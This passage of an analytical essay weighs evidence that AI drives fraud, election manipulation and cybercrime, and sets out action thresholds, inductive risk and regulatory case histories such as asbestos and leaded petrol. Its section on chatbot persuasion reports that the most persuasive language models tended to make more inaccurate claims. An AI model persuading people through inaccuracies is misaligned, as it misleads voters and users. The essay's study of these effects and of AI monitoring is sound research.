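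The Arup case is a poor guide to how common deepfake fraud is. The Hong Kong government said police received three reports of it between January and November 2024. The Hong Kong Police's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* implies about 44,500 deception cases of all kinds that year and losses of roughly HK$9.2 billion. The Arup fraud made up about 2% of those losses. Both cases and losses fell in 2025. Police may have missed some deepfakes, particularly cloned voices on ordinary phone calls, but they would have had to miss a very large number for deepfakes to be driving the city's total.

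### Where the $40 billion forecast comes from

Articles about AI fraud often cite a forecast that it will cost the United States $40 billion a year by 2027. The figure comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which predicted that generative AI could enable fraud losses to rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to that level.

Deloitte started from the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks. Its specialists scored each type on how much generative AI might increase the risk, then chose growth rates for three scenarios in which criminals adopt AI slowly, moderately or aggressively. Deloitte based these rates on past trends and expert judgement, and had no measurements of how much fraud used AI. Biometric Update reports that the slow-adoption scenario came to about $22 billion, a figure that seldom appears in headlines.

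The starting figure is the bigger problem. Internet crime reported to the FBI in 2023 caused $12.5 billion in losses, so Deloitte's $12.3 billion must cover nearly all of that, whether or not the criminals used AI. Later accounts treat the whole figure as losses from AI. For example, AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, describes the $12.3 billion as money lost to deepfake fraud.

The forecast also does not imply that AI would speed up the growth of fraud. Deloitte forecasts growth of 32% a year, but losses reported to the FBI had already grown by about 37% a year between 2019 and 2023. Four more years at that rate would have taken them to about $44 billion, so the forecast could come true without AI having any effect.

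The total is close to the forecast. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion gives $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Complaints that mention AI account for only $0.9 billion of the recorded total, so the match does not confirm that AI is driving the growth.

A separate Deloitte forecast comes closer to a causal estimate because it compares two scenarios. It puts American losses from authorised push payment fraud in 2028 at $14.9 billion in the baseline and at up to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces society's defences. The difference of up to $3.3 billion is an estimate of the harm added in the worse scenario, though it rests on assumptions about the future.

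### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the elections of 2024, many commentators expected AI to flood voters with convincing falsehoods. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued against this in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They examined three ways in which generative AI might make misinformation worse:

- **Quantity.** AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, but there were already far more than anyone could read. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot usually seek it out.
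- **Quality.** AI can make falsehoods more convincing, but their producers could already use photo editing and rarely bothered, because crude material served them well enough.
- **Personalisation.** AI can adapt a message to each reader, but the producer still has to get it in front of that reader, and the evidence that tailored political messages work much better than ordinary ones is weak.

If demand for misinformation limits the harm it does, a larger supply will change little. This argument is weaker where supply was short, for example in languages with few skilled propagandists. It also mostly concerns content that people read or watch, rather than chatbots that respond to them.

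Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the fears against actual cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. For each one, they asked whether its makers meant to deceive anyone and, if so, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

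Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases, including one in which journalists in Venezuela used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. The deceptive content could have been reproduced without AI by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor, typically for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. They concluded that people who want to reduce political misinformation should pay more attention to the demand for it.

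Their cost estimates are valuable because they help show what would have happened without AI. A campaign that would have paid an actor did not need it. But the estimates are per item, and a few hundred dollars is easier to pay for one fake recording than for each of ten thousand different ones. The database also contains only cases that journalists noticed, so it may leave out private messages, machine-written text and the most convincing fakes. A count of cases does not show how many people saw each one or what they believed afterwards.

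In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators traced it to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. They could establish how the call was made and roughly how many phones it reached, but not how many people stayed home because of it.

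### What chatbots can do to opinions

Randomised experiments can measure changes of opinion, and two large ones on chatbots appeared in December 2025.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in a real election. In the United States, about 2,300 people took part before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for television-style advertisements in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

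In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, using 707 political issues. Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same kind of model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, which supports Simon and colleagues on personalisation. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to include many facts in its answers also helped considerably. The most persuasive versions tended to make more inaccurate claims. A month later, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

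These results are good evidence that chatbots can change opinions, and they weaken any blanket claim that AI cannot matter in politics. They do not isolate the effect of misinformation, since much of the persuasion came from accurate claims. The researchers also recruited and paid the participants to talk to a chatbot. A real campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and the voters it most wants to convert are the least likely to do so.

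Suppose that 10 million people vote, 2% of them have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and 3% of those change their vote because of it. The chatbot has moved 6,000 votes, or 0.06% of the total. If the rival campaign runs its own chatbot, the two effects partly cancel out. If the first chatbot were instead built into a service that half the electorate already used, and it changed the votes of 3% of them, it would move 150,000 votes. In this example, reach matters far more than small differences in persuasiveness.

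In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. They added that traditional methods were still much easier to expand. On these estimates, chatbots would have been a somewhat cheaper campaign tool in 2025, but they would not have enabled a campaign to capture an election.

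### The annulled election in Romania

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared no spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, then annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

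In between, President Klaus Iohannis had declassified documents from the security services. The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active in the two weeks before the vote, including almost 800 that dated from 2016 and had been nearly dormant. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The services also counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and said the methods pointed to a state actor. They described Romania as a target of Russian hybrid operations, but the published documents contained no direct proof that Russia had organised the TikTok campaign.

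The court ruled that the campaign had manipulated voters and distorted equal opportunity between candidates. Its reasons included undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI in breach of electoral law. It did not identify any specific AI system or AI-made content, and it did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

The payments and the sudden activity of old accounts were good evidence that somebody had secretly organised support for Georgescu, because genuine enthusiasm would be unlikely to reactivate hundreds of dormant accounts at once. The claim about AI had almost no published support. People can run fake accounts with simple automation or cheap labour, and TikTok's recommendation system, which does rely on machine learning, promotes popular videos whoever makes them. If the court meant that system, it was describing how the platform normally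 works, not a tool that the campaign had deployed.

The claim that the campaign had changed the result was plausible but unproven. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu, so the campaign would have needed a very large effect to get him into the run-off. But the second and third candidates were only 2,740 votes apart, so the campaign could have decided who faced Georgescu by drawing a few thousand more votes from one than from the other.

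Later in December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that, according to the tax authority, the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for a TikTok influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The agency that ran the campaign said others had hijacked it. The security services had compared the same campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine. In early December, few people had considered that a domestic party might have promoted a rival by accident, so most were choosing from an incomplete set of hypotheses.

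In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a report on when courts may cancel elections. It advised that such a decision should set out precisely the violations and the evidence, and should not rest on classified intelligence alone. It also recognised that it is hard to prove online campaigning affected a result. In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment, and described a wide Russian influence campaign. Those charges do not establish how many votes the TikTok accounts gained him, or that AI gained him any.

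The repeat election in May 2025 suggests that many Romanians were willing to vote for a candidate like Georgescu without the campaign of the previous November. The authorities barred Georgescu from running, but George Simion, a nationalist who had allied with him, took 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. The comparison is imperfect because the annulment had angered voters and probably won Simion some of that support.

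## How confident one must be before acting

Most of the evidence on cyberattacks, fraud and elections supports AI only as a possible or probable cause. In the invented country, an analyst first calculated a probability of 0.43 that AI agents were the main cause of the rise in ransomware. A minister cannot decide what to do from that number alone. At 0.43, it may be sensible to make AI companies keep logs but reckless to take a popular product off the market, because withdrawing the product would do much more harm if AI turned out not to be the main cause.

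### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face the same problem. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they must decide how probable it has to be before they accept it. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner concluded that making value judgements is part of a scientist's work. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

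*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) compares a batch of polio vaccine with a batch of roller-skate ball bearings. Tests on a sample from each make it equally probable that the whole batch is good. A manufacturer could reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine, because a bad batch of vaccine could give children polio.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should therefore neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should report the probability and let each user weigh the consequences. For example, the same batch of vaccine might go to children or to pet monkeys, and a probability that the batch is safe may be high enough for a monkey but too low for a child. No single verdict would suit both uses, and the strictest standard would be wrong for the monkeys. On this view, the analyst in the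 invented country should publish the 0.43 without a verdict on whether AI is to blame.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who says the probability is 0.43 accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.43, and so must again judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for the probabilistic view.

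Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, answered Jeffrey differently, arguing that value judgements enter long before anyone has a probability to report. The main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review, at the paper industry's request, settled their disagreements by majority vote.

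When pathologists examine rat liver slides, counting doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous, and the likely error is regulation that costs industry too much. Counting them as harmless risks protecting the public too little. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have removed this problem, because the higher doses left visible liver damage on the slides. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Officials who saw only the totals could not correct for the pathologists' choices.

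Douglas thinks values should affect only how much evidence we ask for, and that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. In a 2009 book, Douglas tied this to responsibility, arguing that because scientists speak with authority, they must not be reckless or negligent about errors they can foresee. The amount of evidence required therefore varies by field. In *Values in Science*, Douglas points out that particle physicists can demand very strong evidence because little happens if they wait, while doctors facing a deadly disease with no treatment can reasonably accept less.

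Douglas's point applies to AI. The FBI's choice of what to label "AI related" and Siegel and colleagues' choice of which gangs to list both affect any probability an analyst later calculates. Software can contain such choices too. *Causal-Audit* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether data recorded over time can support causal conclusions and abstains when the risk of failure is too high. The tool is set to count a false causal claim as far worse than abstaining. A regulator who worries more about missed harms would want a different setting.

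Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the analyst reports a probability and the policymaker decides whether to act on it, still suits the final decision, because a ministry deciding whether to require logs needs a different level of confidence from one deciding whether to impose a ban. But Douglas is right that reporting only a number hides the choices made in reaching it. An analyst who reports a probability of 0.43 should also say how they classified the doubtful cases and what the probability would be if they had classified them differently.

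### The action threshold

Doctors have a formal way of weighing the probability of disease against the harm of a wrong decision. They treat a patient when the probability passes a threshold that depends on the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because malaria kills quickly. They want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on a lung, because chemotherapy is very toxic.

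The same reasoning gives an action threshold for a measure against AI, meaning the probability that AI is the cause above which the measure is expected to do more good than harm. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that AI is the cause.
- *B* is the harm that the measure averts if AI is the cause.
- *C* is the cost of the measure, which society pays either way.
- *M* is the extra loss if AI is not the cause, for example because the real cause goes unaddressed.

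If AI is the cause, acting gains *B* − *C*. If it is not, acting loses *C* + *M*. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected gain from acting is therefore

*p*(*B* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)(*C* + *M*) = *p*(*B* + *M*) − (*C* + *M*).

This is positive when

*p* > (*C* + *M*) ÷ (*B* + *M*).

If *M* is zero, the threshold is *C* ÷ *B*, the cost of the measure as a share of the harm it could avert. Suppose, in this case, that *B* is 10 units, such as millions of pounds or any other common unit of harm, and that the authorities are considering three measures.

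| Measure | Cost (*C*) | Threshold | Expected gain at *p* = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging duties for AI companies | 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Identity checks on users of AI agents | 3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Suspending the product | 8 | 0.8 | −3.7 |

A probability of 0.43 is above the thresholds for logging and identity checks but below the threshold for suspension. Suppose that wrongly blaming AI would do an extra 4 units of harm. The threshold for identity checks would then rise to (3 + 4) ÷ (10 + 4) = 0.5, and 0.43 would no longer be enough. The analyst's later figure of 0.55 would be enough, but the 0.49 produced by a small change of input would not, so the case for identity checks would be very close.

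Giving every measure the same *B* makes the costs easy to compare, but it overstates the direct benefit of logging, which stops few attacks itself. If logging averted only 2 units, its threshold would be 0.5, and a confidence of 0.43 would not justify it. The argument for logging would then depend on the evidence that the logs provide.

The formula gives no answer unless every cost is specified. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests AI models with a scenario that gives the cost of missing an event as 1,000 but omits the cost of an unnecessary intervention. The correct response is to report a probability, flag the missing cost and make no decision. Someone who argues that ransomware does too much damage to wait for proof has likewise described *B* but not *C* or *M*.

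### What a study would be worth

The authorities could also investigate before deciding. A study is worth at most the gain from knowing the answer for certain. For identity checks with *M* at zero, acting at once has an expected gain of 1.3. If a study settled the cause first, the authorities would introduce the checks only if AI were responsible, and the expected gain would be 0.43 × (10 − 3) = 3.01. The study is therefore worth at most 1.71 units, which is the 0.57 chance that AI is not responsible multiplied by the 3 units the checks would then waste.

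Harm that continues during the study reduces this value. Suppose that identity checks would avert 2 units of harm a year for five years, and that their whole cost of 3 is for setting up the system. If AI is the cause, a year's delay allows 2 units of harm that the checks would have averted, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.43 × 2 = 0.86. Waiting a year for the answer is still 0.85 better than acting at once. If the study took two years, waiting would no longer be better.

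Real studies can also be wrong. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not AI was driving the harm, would be worth only 0.77 units if its results came immediately. If the results took a year, waiting for them would leave the authorities only 0.08 units better off than acting at once. Crime is hard to study, so this case is probably more realistic than one with a conclusive study.

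Being able to investigate first also changes the threshold. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat immediately if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between. Suppose the decisive one-year study costs half a unit. Studying first then has an expected gain of 5*p* − 0.5, because checks introduced after the study confirms the cause still avert 8 units at a cost of 3. Acting at once has an expected gain of 10*p* − 3. The authorities should drop the matter if *p* is below 0.1, study it first if *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, and introduce the checks immediately if *p* is higher. Acting at once beats doing nothing when *p* is above 0.3, but at 0.43 studying first is better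 than either.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, apply similar reasoning to audits that find an AI system treating groups of people differently. Under their rule, the choice between fixing the system, collecting more data, continuing to monitor and doing nothing depends on the size of the gap, how reliable the evidence is and what the system does. In simulations, the rule's errors and interventions cost 19.2% less on average than those of a rule based only on the size of the gap, though this result may not carry over to real audits.

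### Reversible measures and growing harms

The case for waiting a year depended on paying for identity checks up front. Suppose instead that the checks cost 0.6 a year and the authorities can stop them at any time. They can then introduce the checks immediately and run the study alongside them. The expected gain in the first year is 0.43 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.26. After the study, they keep the checks only if AI is the cause, which adds an expected 2.41 over the remaining four years. The total is 2.67, compared with 2.41 for waiting and 1.3 for paying up front. If the authorities can withdraw a measure without loss, they can act while they study the cause, so the original threshold of 0.3 applies again.

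*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, gives an example in which a monitor flags a system for possibly giving a confident answer based on an unreliable data source. The monitor's rule requires a higher probability that the data are the problem for stronger interventions. At a probability of 0.977, it cuts off the source and requires two approved sources to agree before the system may give a confident answer. *CENTRY* justifies doing this before anyone knows whether the answer was wrong on the grounds that the change is reversible and targets the component with the highest risk rating.

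Few measures are fully reversible. A company that has left the market may not come back, and users cannot undo a leak of their identity documents. Such losses are a reason to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, the "quasi-option value". *Metis AI* (2026) adds that an ordinary expected-value calculation underweights this value because it treats the decision as a one-time choice.

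Irreversibility can also be a reason to act early, because harms may be permanent too. Nobody can recall an open AI model once criminals have copies. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that society cannot scale back and whose dangers become clear partly through use and partly with time. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves dangerous. The paper proposes a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Of the policies the paper considers, this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee.

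How people learn about a harm also matters. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn mainly from real-world use, because problems come to light sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible. By contrast, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. If Gans's argument applies to ransomware, suspending AI agents would also cut off evidence about what they do. But learning by use works poorly if attackers keep what they gain while regulators are learning.

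Delay does the most damage when existing harm leads to more harm. In the example where identity checks cost 3 at the start, suppose that gangs spend their ransoms on expansion, so that a year's delay forfeits 5 of the 10 units instead of 2. The expected loss from waiting becomes 0.43 × 5 = 2.15, which is more than the 1.71 that even a perfect study is worth, so the authorities should act at once.

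Climate economists have studied this trade-off. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. In realistic calibrations, the irreversibility of emissions usually outweighs the benefit of waiting to learn more, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon. No one has done an equivalent calibration for AI-enabled crime, although its effects should appear much sooner than those of emissions.

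### Where the formula runs into trouble

People will disagree about *B*, *C* and *M* at least as much as about *p*, so it helps to ask how far an estimate would have to move to change the decision. At 0.43, identity checks pass as long as *M* is below about 2.3. Officials who disagree over whether *M* is 0.5 or 2 would therefore reach the same decision, but those who disagree over whether it is 2 or 4 would not. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each.

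A measure can also fail when AI is the cause. If AI agents are causing the rise but attackers switch to an open model, identity checks will prevent little of the harm. *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends the medical formula to treatments that sometimes fail. If *r* is the probability that the measure works when AI is the cause, the threshold becomes (*C* + *M*) ÷ (*rB* + *M*). With *M* at zero and *r* at 0.6, the threshold for identity checks rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If *r* is below 0.3, the threshold is above 1, so even certainty about the cause would not justify the checks. For measures that attackers can easily evade, evidence about whether the measure works may matter more than further evidence about the cause.

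The formula assumes that AI caused either all of the rise or none of it, although AI may have caused part. When *M* is zero, this assumption does not matter, because only the expected amount of averted harm counts. A measure certain to avert 4.3 units is then worth as much as one with a 43% chance of averting 10. When *M* is large, the two measures differ in value, because a measure aimed at a partial cause is not a complete mistake.

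The calculation is harder to use for catastrophes. If suspending a product would do 8 units of harm but avert a disaster of 100,000 units, the threshold is 0.00008, and nobody can tell whether the true probability is above or below that. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even if knowledge may be unobtainable. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort that might be wasted, inquiry is rational when the probability of obtaining it is 0.001. Pascal's wager on the existence of God has the same form. A large enough *B* can justify almost any action, and a large enough *M* can justify not acting, for example if the suspended product was also protecting hospitals from attack.

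Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that averages are a poor guide when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Navaie instead proposes requiring stronger evidence of safety as the possible failures become more severe and less reversible. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but Navaie warns against copying that number because AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate such rates.

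Evidence that strong can be impossible to get. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe AI model is 100 times as bad as delaying a model unnecessarily, and who initially thinks safe and unsafe are equally likely. If the harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests before approving the model. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which is beyond current practice. For rare disasters, the consequences of error can therefore require more evidence than any available study will provide. Some people prefer decision rules that do not use probabilities at all.

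The formula also adds up costs and benefits that fall on different people. Suppose an AI company would pay 2 of the 3 units that identity checks cost and be spared 1 of the 10 units of harm. The company would lose from the checks even if AI were certainly the cause. Hospitals that paid 0.2 units and were spared 4 would want the checks at any probability above 0.05. The company and the hospitals could disagree about whether to act even if they agreed on every fact, including the probability of 0.43. The total expected gain of 1.3 units does not settle whether it is fair to make the company, or its law-abiding users, pay for the hospitals' protection.

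## The costs of blaming AI wrongly and of failing to blame it

In the action threshold calculation, *M* stood for the extra loss from acting against AI when something else is causing the harm. The case for identity checks depended on whether *M* was 2 units or 4, so it matters which losses *M* includes. Clearing AI when it is responsible is also misattribution, and the resulting losses usually fall on different people than those from blaming AI wrongly.

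### What a false accusation costs

Suppose the invented country blames AI agents for the rise in ransomware and restricts them, but the real cause is the growth of the gangs that rent out ransomware. The gangs keep growing while ministers and police focus on AI. Companies also spend money on the wrong defences, such as software to detect AI-written emails, and have less left for offline copies of their data.

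Restricting an AI model takes a useful tool away from lawful users, including defenders who use AI agents to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do. If criminals switch to an open model, the restriction may affect only the defenders.

Restrictions can also outlast the fear that led to them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how this happened with food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and pests. American regulators approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Regulators then needed evidence of safety, which is harder to produce than a suspicion of harm. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed more than 400 animal studies in the early 1980s, it judged only five good enough to support safety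 on their own. It allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and other foods later, but many shoppers still avoided them.

A false accusation also makes later warnings less credible. Someone who learned that the withdrawn paper's 80% figure for AI-driven ransomware was worthless might discount the next warning, even one as careful as the NCSC's.

### Who gains from blaming AI

Companies that sell protection against AI attacks gain when customers think such attacks are common, and they can create that impression without lying by defining "AI attack" broadly. An organisation that has suffered a break-in also has a motive to blame AI, because customers, insurers and courts may forgive it more readily for falling to a new kind of attacker than for leaving a known flaw open for a year. The NCSC found that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, so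 a victim may be using AI as an excuse even when AI was involved.

Employers can make ordinary layoffs look better by attributing them to AI. *Australian companies face 'AI washing' claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reports that the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts in November 2026 as part of an overhaul based on AI. Some of the work will go to the consulting firm Accenture, mainly in India. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney, asked why Qantas first had to transfer the work to other people if AI was making the jobs redundant. He pointed out that a company may be criticized for cutting costs but can seem innovative if it presents the same cuts as an AI transformation. Qantas says that automation will follow the transfer, so AI may yet replace some of these workers. But Australian interest rates were at an 18-year high, which gave companies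 a reason to cut costs with or without AI.

American figures on AI layoffs also depend on employers' statements. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons that employers give when they announce cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) adds that total announced cuts in the first seven months of 2026 were 41% lower than a year earlier. If AI were only adding to the usual number of layoffs, the total should have risen. Either other causes of layoffs faded while AI's effect grew, or some employers gave a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway. The count doesn't show which. A government that accepted the employers' reasons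 might retrain people to work with AI when their jobs had moved abroad.

### Who gains from clearing AI

AI developers have the most obvious interest in denying that their products cause harm, since an admission can lead to restrictions and lawsuits. Employers may come to share that interest. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that a law signed in September 2026 requires employers to make extra disclosures when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law should produce better information if employers answer honestly, but it also gives a company that replaced workers with AI a reason to name another cause.

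Public agencies can also prefer not to find a cause. Hansen and Tickner cite three reasons that Ozonoff and Boden gave in 1987. Once an agency acknowledges a hazard, the public expects it to act and may ask why it did not act sooner. The remedy often conflicts with other aims, such as economic growth. The affected industry may accuse the agency of creating hysteria.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects cases in which people ignored warnings that proved right. One of the longest cases is asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs. In 1906 the doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people who worked in the same room. Gee and Greenberg,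 in *Asbestos* (2001), note that nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. Murray also said that factories now took more trouble to control the dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

British inspectors looked at asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a government study of 363 British workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and in none of those with less than four. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. In 1998, a century after Deane's warning, the government decided to ban all asbestos.

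Gee and Greenberg put the expected toll from asbestos in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the following decades. If each life is worth €1 million, a value common in transport studies, 400,000 deaths come to €400 billion. In a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, Heerings estimated that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs.

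By 1964, most experts had accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. On Heerings's figures, about two-thirds of the Dutch loss therefore came from waiting after the cause was known. The asbestos case thus supports acting on early suspicion less strongly than its hundred-year delay suggests. It more strongly supports inexpensive investigation of suspicions, since a survey of Murray's factory would have cost very little.

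### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its new engine from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead would do it. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) reports that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. In 1924 and 1925 about a dozen workers at the plants that made the additive died, some of them after violent hallucinations.

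At a government conference in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal before anyone noticed. Industry representatives replied that nobody had shown any danger to the public. A committee then studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and urged the government to continue the research, but it did not. For about the next 40 years, the manufacturers paid for all the studies.

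Research financed by the additive's manufacturers had a serious flaw. The toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory they funded, compared men who handled the additive with other men at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless at those levels. Critics objected that the second group had been breathing the same fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that industry had already contaminated nearly everyone, and that modern people carried several hundred times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had therefore never had an unexposed group. Comparing ransomware in two countries to measure AI's effect has the same weakness when AI reaches both.

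The manufacturers also hid the alternatives. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on petrol blended with alcohol and praised the fuel to other engineers. By 1925 General Motors was making money from lead, and Midgley denied that any other additive would work.

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that General Motors planned to fit to its cars. It finished in 1995, 70 years after the conference. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that the decline raised average IQ by 5 to 6 points, a gain worth $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born each year. Part of the decline came from manufacturers removing lead from food cans and household paint in the same period.

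### How often each mistake happens

Asbestos and leaded petrol show that missing a cause can do enormous harm, but not that missed causes are more common than false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to count the false alarms. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They checked each one against reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, failing those, scientific journals.

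A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The published list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
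| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine cases were American. Regulators held back food irradiation and required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn in case a plant disease did as much damage as it had the year before, but it did not.

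The review's figure of four out of 88 mainly measures how reliable critics of regulation were, because most of the cases came from four works, several of them by such critics. These critics were often wrong, and counted acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer as scares. The figure therefore doesn't show how often precaution fails. To find that, researchers would have to start with a complete list of precautionary measures and see how many turned out to be unnecessary.

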